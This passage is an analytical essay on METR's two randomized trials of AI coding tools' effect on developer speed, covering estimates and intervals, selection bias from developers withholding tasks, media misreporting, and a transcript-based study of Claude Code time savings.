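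Several commentators used the result to question the economic case for AI. In *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) wrote that, if general and replicable, the result was "a serious blow to generative AI's flagship use case", and he quoted METR's caveats at length. The Atlantic's *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* (2025) called the study "genuinely astonishing" and argued that the promise of distant productivity gains was propping up the American economy. Fortune presented the result as a challenge to the prevailing view that AI makes workplaces more efficient. However, the study covered only sixteen experts working on code they knew well, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about a whole economy.

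Becker had expected people to conclude that AI was bad for programming, and told McKenzie he was pleasantly surprised by how carefully they discussed the result. But the finding kept circulating after the tools it described were out of date. In July 2026, five months after METR had reported signs of a speedup, a news digest on the Chinese portal Sina ran the story under a headline meaning "AI coding makes developers 19% less efficient", *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026). The headline is wrong even for early 2025, because it treats 19% more time as 19% less speed.

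## The second trial's estimates and what they support

The table sets METR's two estimates from the second trial beside the first trial's result.

| | Developers | Change in completion time | 95% interval | Time with AI for a task that takes 60 minutes without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes (37 to 65) |
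| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes (51 to 65) |

The new figures, which METR calls its "raw results", are not corrected for the missing developers and tasks, so they probably understate the speedup.

### Intervals that include zero

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's results are enough to show that AI saved time. METR did not publish the probability of getting such estimates by chance, but it can be roughly calculated from the intervals. If AI had no effect on the returning developers, an estimate at least as far from zero as theirs would occur about one time in six. For the new developers, it would occur about half the time.

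AI may still have had an effect. Effects near the estimate fit the data better than those near the ends of the interval. For the returning developers, a true time saving of 30% would fit slightly better than no effect. Their interval is so wide that the trial could easily have missed a large benefit.

The new developers' interval is narrower and so more informative. An average saving of much more than 15% is hard to reconcile with the results for the tasks they submitted, and those results rule out a halving of their time. But the trial was too small to detect a saving of 4%. METR would have needed about nine times as many tasks from new developers for the interval around a 4% estimate to just exclude zero.

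Neither interval includes the 19% slowdown estimated in the first trial. But that estimate also has a wide interval, so a comparison has to allow for the uncertainty in both trials.

### An overall estimate

METR did not calculate an overall estimate, but its published figures are enough for a rough one. The usual method is to average the logarithms of the two groups' estimates, weighting each by 1 divided by the square of its standard error so that the more precise estimate counts more. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so on the log scale the standard errors are about 0.144 for the returning developers and 0.063 for the new ones. This gives the new developers about 84% of the weight.

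The weighted average is −0.067, which converts to 6% less time with AI. Its standard error is 0.058, and the interval runs from roughly 16% less time to 5% more. Weighting the groups by number of developers would give almost the same estimate, because new developers made up 82% of the participants.

The result matches the 6% that TFD calculated from the individual tasks. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it adds no evidence about AI because both figures come from the same trial.

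The overall estimate of 6% is easiest to interpret if AI had about the same effect on both groups. If the effects differed, 6% is only the average for the mix of people METR recruited, and a trial with more returning developers would have produced a larger estimate. Either way, 6% represents the second trial better than 18%, which describes ten of the 57 participants.

### Why new developers might have gained less

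The gap between 18% and 4% could easily be due to chance. A calculation from METR's intervals suggests that if AI helped both groups equally, a gap at least this big would appear about one time in three. There were also only ten returning developers, so one or two people could change their average considerably. TFD fitted a model in which AI's effect varies by developer, and found that tasks took 7% less time with AI overall, but 25% less for the developer who gained the most.

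If the difference is real, the projects probably don't explain it, because some of the new developers worked on smaller and younger projects, where METR would expect AI to help more.

Differences between the two groups of developers are a more plausible explanation. The returning developers had all worked with AI in the first trial, and most of that trial's participants kept using Cursor afterwards, so they may have had more practice than the new recruits. They may also have joined for a different reason. One told METR that they liked using AI but also wanted to help update METR's data. New recruits had less reason to accept working without AI, so their group may have lost more of the people who benefit most from it. METR has not tested either explanation.

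The returning developers also knew that METR had found them slower with AI in the first trial. Some may have used AI more carefully as a result, or reported their hours differently. Either change could have increased the measured time saving even if the tools had not improved.

### The change since early 2025

The evidence that AI became more helpful between the two trials is stronger than the evidence that it saved time in the second. The first trial's interval and the returning developers' interval overlap between 2% and 9% more time, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is larger than chance would readily explain. Checking this requires an interval for the difference itself.

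In the first trial, the developers took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. In the second, the returning developers took 0.82 times as long. Dividing 0.82 by 1.19 gives 0.69, so the time taken with AI relative to the time taken without it was 31% lower in the second trial. METR did not publish this ratio or an interval for it.

If the trials' errors are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. The first trial's standard error is about 0.08 and the returning developers' is 0.144, so the combined standard error is the square root of 0.08² + 0.144², or about 0.165. The difference in logarithms is −0.372. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval for the ratio from 0.50 to 0.95. The interval excludes 1, the ratio that would mean no change.

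The groups are not quite the same, because only ten of the 16 original developers returned. In METR's rough individual estimates for the first trial, AI sped up four of the 16. If most of those four returned, AI slowed the returning group by less than 19% in the first trial and 0.69 overstates the change, but if most did not, the change was larger. A first-trial estimate for the same ten developers would show which is true, but METR's post does not include one.

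A slightly smaller slowdown among the ten developers in the first trial would undo the result. Suppose they did a proportionate share of that trial's tasks, which would make the standard error for them alone about 0.10. If their slowdown was also 19%, the interval for the change would run from 0.49 to 0.97. If it was less than about 16%, the interval would include 1, or no change.

Comparing the new developers with the first trial also suggests an improvement, with a ratio of 0.81 (interval 0.66 to 0.98). This comparison is weaker evidence about the tools because the people and projects were different, and AI might have helped the new developers more even in early 2025.

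None of these ratios shows why the results changed. Between the trials, the models and tools improved, developers gained practice, METR cut the pay, and some participants found it harder to report their time. The ratio of 0.69 combines the effects of all these changes, along with any change in which tasks developers chose to submit.

### METR's two claims

METR believes AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, though early 2026 is slightly later than the period the trial's data cover. Its warning about "very weak evidence" concerns the size of the change, not its direction.

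The two claims are compatible, and the ratio calculated above is consistent with both. Its interval includes only improvements, but they range from a 5% reduction in relative time to a halving. The size of the improvement would therefore be very uncertain even if nobody had declined to take part or held back a task.

An increase in speedup also does not necessarily mean that AI saved time. If developers had gone from taking 19% longer with AI to taking 2% longer, AI would have become more helpful but would still have slowed them slightly. Elsewhere in the post, METR goes further and writes that late-2025 AI "likely accelerated open-source developers". The intervals alone do not establish this, but it becomes more plausible if METR is right that the missing developers and tasks were mostly ones that AI would have sped up.

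METR later collected some separate evidence about the direction of change by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The survey asked how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answer was 1.3 times as valuable for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. These figures measure the increase in the work's value, so they cannot be compared directly with the trials' changes in completion time.

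The survey offers only weak support. METR questioned people once, so the figure for 2025 depends on how they remembered their work a year earlier. The first trial took place around that time, and its participants believed AI was saving them time when it was not. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR also treated a fall in someone's estimates from 2025 to 2026 as a possible sign of careless answering, which could bias the results towards a rising trend. But it removed only ten of 359 responses across several kinds of inconsistency, so this can have had little effect on the medians.

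### Newsletters, blogs and headlines

The February post was difficult to summarize in a headline. After the first trial, METR (2025) had explained that it writes its own short summaries partly because people with less context will otherwise supply them. But the title and one-line description of the February post (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) are about changing the experiment, and neither contains an estimate. Readers who wanted a number had to choose among 18%, 4% and the first trial's 19%.

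The first newsletters to cover the post focused more on the developers who refused to work without AI than on the estimates. On 27 February, Alberto (2026), in *Weekly Top Picks #115*, wrote that METR's study had "flipped", but called the refusal "the real finding". The estimates did change from a slowdown to a speedup, though "flipped" implies more certainty than the intervals allow. Web Directions, a conference organizer for software professionals, included the post in a March reading list as a sign of how much developers had come to rely on AI tools, and did not mention the estimates.

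Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, reported in late February that the original participants had an 18% speedup, but he left out the interval. He added that new participants had gained less and noted that METR's lower pay had contributed to its recruitment problems. But he also wrote that METR had declared its earlier result "obsolete", a word METR does not use in the post. He said that "no one" wanted to work without AI, although 57 people had agreed to do so for about half their tasks. He inferred that newer models had made developers even faster since the trial, which is plausible, but the trial did not measure it.

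The 18% figure soon circulated without these qualifications. The posts that Bowley corrected left out the new developers, who made up more than four fifths of the participants and had a much smaller estimate. Bowley overcorrected slightly by writing that METR could not complete the experiment. METR had collected data on more than 800 tasks but did not trust the data.

Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes in full METR's warning about "very weak evidence" but still calls the productivity gain "pretty significant now". The post also assumes that participants were using Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That model came out in November 2025, three months after the trial began, so participants could not have used it for the earlier tasks.

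Other writers continued to present the slowdown as current. On 13 April, a post on the blog jasonmoon-dev.pages.dev (2026) said that METR had updated its research in February and that the headline finding "hasn't changed". METR had reported the opposite. The post also describes the 19% slowdown as a comparison with "matched developers" who had no access to AI, but METR compared tasks done by the same developers with and without AI.

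At the end of May, The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reported that METR had tried to repeat its study and could not. The article describes the 2025 slowdown but omits METR's new data and both of the new estimates, even though the data leaned towards a speedup. Its headline adds that, according to research, AI "might be making them worse". The article also presents checking errors, steering the AI and waiting for it as the established causes of the slowdown, although METR had called its analysis of the causes speculative.

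Some later accounts were much more careful. An article on the technology publisher O'Reilly's site gives both estimates with their intervals and explains that they probably understate the speedup because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. However, it describes 18% less time as an "18% improvement in speed", when the correct figure is 22%. It also argues that developers who rely heavily on AI "lose the ability to work without it as a reference point". METR's participants said that they did not want to work without AI, but the trial did not test whether they had become worse at doing so.

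In *What AI code costs you after it is written*, Vonk (October 2026) also reported both intervals and criticized people who still used the 19% "as a club". He thought the first trial was better evidence that developers cannot judge their own speed. But he wrote that METR considered its new data very weak evidence "for a speedup", when METR had said this about the size of the change since early 2025. He also called it "settled" that AI had made writing code faster, which METR's trial could not establish.

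## Missing developers and withheld tasks

METR's second trial could miss data when developers declined to join, held back some of their tasks, or did not finish tasks they had submitted. METR also cut the pay, which probably affected who joined. The confidence intervals do not account for the missing data or the pay cut.

### Developers who would not join

While METR was recruiting for the second trial, a growing share of developers said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even at $50 an hour and on tasks they chose themselves. METR does not say how large the share was. Six of the 16 developers from the first trial did not take part again, but METR does not say how many of them refused for this reason.

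The trial's design makes these refusals one-sided, because developers who rely on AI have to give it up on about half of their tasks, while those who dislike it can ignore it even when it is allowed. The trial therefore loses the people who expect the most from AI. If they are right about how much it helps them, the average time saving among those who remain is lower than it would be if the others had joined. METR thinks it is probably missing the most active adopters, who may be the people of most interest. METR ultimately wants to know how fast engineers at AI companies work, and they are probably among the heaviest users of these tools.

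Becker and colleagues raised this possibility when they wrote up the first trial. Nobody had mentioned it during recruitment, but after the trial one participant said they were unlikely to join another because they did not want to risk losing AI on half of their work. The first trial may therefore have had a mild form of the same bias. If the bias then grew, and nothing else distorted the comparison, AI's helpfulness increased more between the two trials than their results suggest.

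### Tasks that never reached the coin flip

Among developers who did join, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One new developer admitted to "heavily biased sampling" and described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

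If the developer with the 20-hour tasks estimated correctly, AI would have cut the time each one took by 90%, but none of that saving appears in the data. The pay should have encouraged the developer to submit the tasks. At $50 an hour, and assuming METR paid for all the time, 20 hours without AI would have earned $1,000 and two hours with it $100. The developer evidently disliked the work enough to pass up the money.

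An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, 60 of them take 0.95 hours each and the other 40 take 0.5 hours each.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100 | 77 | 23% |
| The 60, and half of the 40 | 80 | 67 | 16% |
| Only the 60 | 60 | 57 | 5% |

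The true saving in total time is 23%. If developers hold back half of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up most, the apparent saving is 16%, and if they hold back all 40, it is 5%. If they submit a fraction q of the 40, it is (3 + 20q)/(60 + 40q). The coin flip works properly in every case, and each result is correct for the tasks that developers submitted.

METR's regression on logarithms averages percentage changes instead of adding up hours, so it would give somewhat different savings of 27%, 19% and 5%. Withholding tasks would still reduce the estimated savings by about as much.

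METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld tasks, and the share of tasks they withheld is unknown. Suppose everyone in the example has the same mix of tasks and 40% of developers withhold some. If those developers withhold half of the tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial loses only eight of the 40 such tasks, and the measured saving is 21%. If they withhold all of them, the measured saving is 18%. This supports the caveat in METR's post that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks and that this limits the bias. But at the top of METR's range, half of the developers withheld tasks, and the calculation leaves out developers who never joined the trial.

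The first trial also had an unusual selection of tasks, but this was due to its design rather than developers' dislike of working without AI. METR had asked for tasks of two hours or less, so developers described theirs as ordinary work but smaller than average. The trial also left out other parts of a maintainer's job, such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Small, clearly defined tasks may suit AI better, but they may also be the ones an expert finishes fastest without it, so Becker and colleagues could not say whether the selection made AI look more or less helpful.

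### Tasks left unfinished

Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish a task if it was assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. METR considered this less serious than the refusals and withheld tasks, but did not publish the number of unfinished tasks in each condition.

If a developer abandons a task after the coin flip, the task is missing from only one side of the comparison, which can bias the result. This differs from never submitting the task, which removes it from both sides and leaves the comparison fair for the other tasks.

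If developers abandon AI-disallowed tasks because the work is dull, and the tasks would have taken about as long as forecast, the regression can adjust for the loss. It cannot if the abandoned tasks turn out to be much harder than the developers expected.

In a hypothetical set of ten AI-disallowed tasks, each forecast to take one hour, eight take one hour and two take three hours, for an average of 1.4 hours. A matching set of AI-allowed tasks takes 20% less time, or 1.12 hours on average. If developers abandon the two three-hour tasks only when they can't use AI, the AI-disallowed average falls to one hour, and AI appears to make tasks take 12% longer. A regression on the logarithms of task times, which gives less weight to very long tasks, would find almost no difference.

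*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for this kind of trial, describes a similar case but gets the direction of the bias wrong. In its example, the people without AI who find the tasks hardest drop out. The more skilled people who remain work faster or better than the full group would have, so AI will look less helpful than it is, not more helpful as the paper concludes.

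The developer who finished no AI-disallowed tasks poses a separate problem, because METR can compare this person's times with AI only to other people's times without it. Including them makes AI look worse if they usually take longer than forecast, and better if they usually finish early. Giving each developer their own baseline reduces this problem. TFD found a 7% saving using a model with such baselines, close to the 6% found without them, so differences in who finished which tasks probably did not distort the overall estimate much. However, this check cannot detect a developer abandoning their own hardest tasks.

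In the first trial, developers left almost equal numbers of tasks unfinished in the two conditions. If abandoned AI-disallowed tasks had caused the slowdown, developers who finished all of theirs should have had a smaller slowdown. Becker and colleagues found a larger one, at 42%. This suggests that abandoned tasks didn't create the slowdown, but removing three of the 16 developers can change the estimate a great deal by chance.

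### Less pay

Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that developers became more selective mainly because they expected more from AI, and that the pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. METR cannot separate these causes using the trial data because it cut pay while the tools were improving.

The lower pay could move the estimate in either direction. Cutting the rate from $150 to $50 an hour probably drove away more of the developers who rely on AI, because it compensated them less for working without it. Their absence would make the time saving look too small. But $50 an hour is less likely to attract senior engineers with well-paid alternatives. In the first trial, AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well. If the lower rate mainly discouraged experts on mature projects, the developers who remained may have gained more from AI than the ones METR lost.

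METR's 2026 survey of technical workers gives a rough idea of how much people might want in return for working without AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR treats this as weak evidence. It did not know the respondents' salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from employer and location. Answers varied widely, and some people offered more than their estimated pay. Still, if the median is even roughly right, METR might have to pay developers a good deal more than their normal rate to work without AI.

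METR has suggested shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, to get more developers to do their assigned tasks. A day or two without AI is easier to accept than several weeks, and METR could afford a higher rate for fewer hours. But a short trial would leave less time for the larger tasks that developers now avoid doing without AI.

### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR concludes from the refusals and withheld tasks that its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers. This can only be a claim about the direction of the bias, because the estimate also contains random error. The 18% for returning developers could be too high by chance even if every selection effect lowers it.

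The missing work makes METR's estimate too low only if AI saves more time on that work than on the work METR measured. Developers choose which tasks to withhold based on how much time they expect AI to save, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. If they are unrelated to the time AI actually saves, AI should help as much on the missing tasks as on the rest, and leaving them out doesn't bias the estimate.

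Developers in the first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, but they could roughly tell which tasks it helped with most. Becker and colleagues describe the developers' forecasts as calibrated "in a relative way". METR's claim requires only this kind of accuracy. If developers in the second trial were equally good at ranking their tasks, the tasks they withheld would have had above-average time savings.

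The first trial gives a reason not to correct the estimate using developers' own expectations. AI saved roughly no time on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time. The developer who expected AI to cut 20 hours of work to two may have been just as over-optimistic. The comparison is only rough evidence because it used small groups of tasks.

There is less evidence about the developers who refused to join. Developers may know which of their own tasks suit AI without being able to judge whether they gain more from it than their colleagues do. Those who refuse to work without AI may be unusually good at using it, or may find programming more pleasant with it. In the first trial, some developers found working with AI easier even though it was slower. If many developers refused for the sake of comfort, the missing developers may save no more time with AI than the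 others.

TFD looked for the same pattern in the second trial's data by separating the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour from the rest. AI cut completion time by 12% on those tasks and by 5% on the others. METR's argument depends on a difference in this direction, and this one was measured with the newer tools.

TFD's comparison has several weaknesses. TFD first used the forecast saving in minutes directly, got odd results, and switched to a cut-off. It then chose a high cut-off because that widened the gap between the groups, and it gave no confidence intervals. The number of minutes saved also depends on the length of the task as well as on how much AI helps. A task that a developer expects to shrink from ten hours to nine counts as a large saving, while one expected to shrink from 50 minutes to five does not. Grouping tasks by the forecast percentage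 saved would better test whether developers know where AI helps.

### An adjustment to about 20%

TFD also tried to estimate how large the saving might be if the missing tasks and developers were included. The calculation assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, and that AI helps both more than average.

To account for the withheld tasks, TFD added the 7-point gap between 12% and 5% to the overall saving of 6%, giving 13% for the missing half. The average of 6% and 13% is 9.5%. To account for the missing developers, TFD took the largest estimated gain for any developer, 25%, and raised it to 28.5% with the same adjustment for missing tasks. The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%. TFD reports 20%, and rounding in the published inputs may explain the difference.

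Most of the increase comes from the assumption about missing developers. Allowing for missing tasks alone raises the saving from 6% to 9.5%. The rest depends on assuming that the average missing developer would gain as much as whichever of the 57 participants appears to have gained most. The 30% to 50% of developers who withheld tasks still submitted others, so METR's figures do not show that half of the data is missing.

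TFD chose these values to see how large the effect of selection might be, and says that none of the results is a best guess. The true saving could exceed 20%, because the calculation uses only gains that appear in the trial, and the developers who stayed away may have had tasks on which AI saved far more time. The exercise shows that a modest measured saving is compatible with a true saving several times larger, but not that the true saving is that large.

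### Effects in the other direction

Other changes could make AI look more helpful than it is. For example, Becker and colleagues warned that developers' skill at working by hand could fade. Suppose a task used to take a developer an hour by hand. After a year of using coding agents, the developer needs 70 minutes by hand and an hour with AI. A trial would find that AI reduces the time by 14%, although the developer is no faster with AI than they used to be without it.

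The 14% would still be correct in one sense, because this developer would now work more slowly without AI. But it would be misleading about whether AI has increased what they can do, which matters more given METR's interest in faster AI research. Neither trial measured how quickly the same developers worked without AI before they began using it, so METR cannot tell how much skill they have lost, if any.

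Reluctance may also affect how hard people work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists two such effects. In "resentful demoralization", people who know they are missing out on AI try less hard, which makes AI look better than it is. In "compensatory rivalry", they work harder to prove that they can manage without it, which makes AI look worse than it is. In METR's trials, each developer works both with and without AI, and may be discouraged on one task and competitive on the next. METR also pays by the hour, so developers lose no money by working slowly on a task they resent.

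A developer who hates working without AI might also secretly use it on an AI-disallowed task, which would make the measured time saving too small. METR found few such cases in the first trial's screen recordings, but it may have had no recordings to check in the second. Developers with coding agents attempt a different mix of tasks and find it hard to report their times while agents run. Both problems add errors whose direction is hard to predict.

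METR's view that the bias is mostly downward is reasonable, but it remains a judgement. Developers told METR that they were refusing and withholding work because of AI, and both trials suggest that developers can roughly tell which tasks AI helps with. The evidence that these developers lost skill or put in less effort is much weaker. METR cannot calculate the size of the bias from any of this evidence.

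### Why better tools make the problem worse

A larger effect is normally easier for a trial to detect, but here it also gives developers more reason to avoid the trial. In the invented example, suppose AI improves until the 40 tasks it helps with most take 15 minutes instead of 30. The true saving rises from 23% to 33%. But developers who were willing to do half of those tasks by hand may now refuse to do any that way. If so, the apparent saving falls from 16% to 5%, and a researcher who saw only these results would conclude that AI had become less useful.

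METR expects the selection effects to become "more dramatic" as AI keeps improving and developers expect more of it. In the report on its 2026 survey, METR also notes that working without AI may take more and more extra effort, which would make randomized trials increasingly expensive. Higher pay might keep some developers in a trial, but METR would have to keep raising it to get a comparable group each time. Otherwise, it could not tell whether the results changed because of the tools or because of who was still willing to take part.

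### Randomizing developers instead of tasks

One alternative is to randomize by developer instead of by task, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. METR expects this to reduce some of the task selection. Under the present design, developers withhold tasks because they might be assigned to do them without AI. A developer who knows they can use AI throughout has no reason to withhold tasks.

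Developers in the group without AI would still have a reason to leave their most tedious tasks out of the trial, since they could do them later with AI. The groups would then be working on different kinds of task, and a difference in their times might have nothing to do with AI. METR could collect everyone's task list before assigning the groups, but developers would then have the same reason as now to leave tasks off their lists.

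If developers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI on all their tasks, more of them would probably refuse to join. Someone who won't give up AI for half of their tasks would have a 50% chance of giving it up for all of them. Others might join and then quit if assigned to the group without AI, which would remove people from only one side of the comparison. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gives participants one of two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI.

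Assigning each developer to only one condition would also reduce the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. Some people habitually take longer than they forecast, and others finish early. These habits affect both conditions about equally when every developer works in both, but with separate groups, one may look slow because it happens to contain more people who underestimate their tasks.

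To estimate the loss roughly, suppose these habits have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, so that about one developer in six takes at least 35% longer, relative to their forecasts, than is typical. With 57 developers doing about 14 tasks each, the standard error of the overall estimate would rise from 0.058 to about 0.096. The interval around a 6% saving would run from roughly 23% less time to 13% more, instead of 16% less to 5% more. METR would need more than 150 developers to regain the precision it had with 57, and it was already struggling to recruit.

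The 0.3 is only an assumption. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues found that knowing which developer did a task added little to their predictions once they had the forecast, so the habits may vary less than this and the loss of precision may be smaller. But a smaller loss would not persuade anyone to spend the whole trial working without AI.

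## Parallel agents and the evidence from Claude Code transcripts

Some developers in the second trial found it hard to report their times because they did other work while a coding agent ran. METR considers this problem less serious than the refusals and withheld tasks, but it thinks the recorded times are unreliable for developers who run several agents at once.

Suppose a developer has some tasks that would each take an hour by hand. With a coding agent, each task takes ten minutes of writing instructions, 40 minutes in which the agent works alone, and ten minutes of review. That is still an hour, but only 20 minutes of it is the developer's active time. The developer saves no time by watching the agent work, but can finish two tasks in 70 minutes instead of 120 by starting the second while the agent works on the first.

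| Tasks under way at once | Time until all are finished | Time by hand | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | None |
| 2 | 70 minutes | 120 minutes | 42% |
| 3 | 80 minutes | 180 minutes | 56% |
| 5 | 100 minutes | 300 minutes | 67% |

With five tasks the developer is busy the whole time, so adding more would not increase the percentage saved. The table also leaves out the time spent switching between tasks. If the developer needs five minutes before each review to remember the task, five tasks take 125 minutes and the saving falls to 58%.

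Suppose METR asks how long each task took when the developer did two at once. The developer could answer 60 minutes by counting from start to finish, 35 by splitting the 70 minutes between the two tasks, or 20 by counting only active time. Compared with an hour by hand, these answers imply that AI saved 0%, 42% or 67% of the time.

Amy Deng, the METR researcher who studied Claude Code transcripts, argues that METR's trial design may understate what AI can do because developers complete issues one at a time. This affects developers who sit and wait, since their waiting counts as time spent on the task. If they switch to other work and correctly subtract the time spent on it, the 20 minutes of active time already reflect the gain.

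Parallel work can also make AI look more helpful than it is. If a developer works on an AI-disallowed task while waiting for an agent, checking on the agent interrupts that task. Any interruption they forget to subtract from the task's time makes working without AI look slower. In its later pilot on a fixed research task, METR gave each participant eight hours of active human time, so time the agents spent running alone did not count toward the limit.

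### How many people work this way

Most people who use coding agents still run one at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) examined how people used OpenAI's Codex during one week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents running at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% ran one at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point. These figures record each person's peak, and a 30-second overlap was enough to count, so they don't show how much of the week people had agents running in parallel.

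The agents' total running time would not measure how long people worked either. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while an employee at the 99th percentile accumulated about 71 hours in an average day.

People mostly start extra agents to avoid waiting. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who were very experienced with parallel sessions. Eight usually ran three at once. Interviewees sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stopped to ask a question, or lost track of which session was working on which feature. One, who ran five or six sessions at a time, was nearly always answering the agents' questions or redirecting them, and compared it to "full-time coding again".

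The timing problem probably affected only a minority of METR's open-source developers in late 2025, but it would be much worse in a trial at OpenAI.

### Estimating time from transcripts

Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session, including the person's messages and what the agent did in response, so Deng did not have to ask people how long they had worked. She used 5,305 transcripts that seven METR technical staff had produced in January 2026, leaving out any with confidential information. For each person and day, she calculated a *time savings factor*, which is the estimated time to do the work without AI divided by the human time spent on it with AI.

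The definition comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), in which Claude estimated the time with and without AI for 100,000 chats. The average saving was about 80%, or a factor of five. Deng instead worked out the time with AI from when people typed their messages, so she needed a model to estimate only the time without AI.

She divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several sessions. Someone who writes to one session at 9:02 and another at 9:08, then to both again between 9:30 and 9:40, has been active in two windows, or 20 minutes. If the first session's work would have taken 60 minutes by hand and the second's 40, the factor is 100/20, or 5.

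The windows can overcount or undercount the time a person spends working. A message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes of work. But if someone spends half an hour reading the agent's code, most of that time goes uncounted and the factor comes out too high. Some advanced users also have software that writes messages to agents for them, which can look like human typing. Deng checked 100 messages from the most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes of this kind.

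To estimate the time without AI, Deng first had GPT-4o shorten the transcripts by summarizing what the agent did, while keeping the changes to the code. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the parts that had succeeded. Deng's instructions excluded failed or abandoned work, setting up agents, and fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. GPT-5 had to infer success from how the user behaved. Work counted as a success if the user thanked the agent or moved on to a new topic without complaint, and as a failure if the user told the agent to try again.

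### How good are the judge's estimates?

Deng compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 made by people. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and one estimated another eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, though they were occasionally further off.

The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83. Deng points out that this is higher than the correlations in Anthropic's study, which were 0.67 for software developers and 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic compared estimates with the time developers had recorded for each task, and gave Claude little more than the task's title and description. Deng compared a model's estimate with a person's estimate, and nobody did the work without AI to see how long it took.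 Her result shows that GPT-5 and METR's staff largely agreed on which tasks were big, but both could be wrong about how long the tasks would have taken.

The correlation also doesn't reveal a consistent error, since it would still be 0.83 if GPT-5 had doubled all its estimates. In most of the 34 cases, GPT-5's estimate was longer than the human one.

For one staff member, Deng also compared GPT-5's daily totals with how many lines of code the person had added or deleted. The line counts explained about 46% of the day-to-day variation in those totals. This is fairly weak support, because GPT-5's input included the code changes, so it may have given longer time estimates for longer changes.

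### Seven people's results

The table gives Deng's results for each person. A *main agent* is one that the person works with directly, and it may start other agents. The last column, which is not in her study, multiplies the factor by the hours of use to show roughly how long each day's output would have taken without AI.

| Staff member | Time savings factor | Average main agents running at once | Hours of use per active day | Implied hours of work without AI |
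|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.62 | 2.32 | 11.32 | 132 |
| B | 6.34 | 1.52 | 4.05 | 26 |
| C | 5.08 | 1.40 | 3.87 | 20 |
| D | 3.90 | 1.17 | 1.98 | 8 |
| E | 3.33 | 1.19 | 2.99 | 10 |
| F | 3.15 | 1.26 | 3.19 | 10 |
| G | 2.11 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 3 |

Deng describes the factors as ranging from about 1.5 to 13. This is wider than the range in the table, apparently because it includes each person's day-to-day variation.

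A's result is hard to take literally. At 132 hours a day for 26 active days, A would have done more than 3,400 hours of work in January, or over a year and a half of full-time work. The mean and median factors for A's individual sessions were fairly close, so a few extreme sessions do not explain the result. The highest factor was 196, from a session in which A sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 tools for building knowledge graphs. GPT-5 estimated that the evaluation would have taken 785 minutes, or about 13 hours, by hand.

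### A soft upper bound

Deng calls these factors a soft upper bound. She believes the staff's real productivity gains were substantially smaller, partly because people give agents low-value work they would not have done by hand.

GPT-5 probably also overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI. If someone quit a session without complaining, it tended to count the work as successful. It processed each session separately, so it could count the same work twice if an attempt failed, the user didn't say so, and they tried again in a new session. METR's staff also mostly do work they specialize in, and would finish it faster than the generic experienced engineer described in Deng's instructions.

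People discard a lot of what agents write. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of how people use coding agents in practice, found that only 59.4% of agent-written code in its sessions ended up in the changes that users saved to their projects. Agents had overwritten some of the rest, which should not affect Deng's estimates much because she asked GPT-5 to consider only the final output. But if a user deletes code after a session, the transcript contains no sign that the code failed.

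Deng also asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made them on that day's tasks. Every answer was below the factor she had calculated, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, so the true savings could be lower still. However, METR's staff know about that result and may have overcorrected for it. In METR's 2026 survey, its own employees reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

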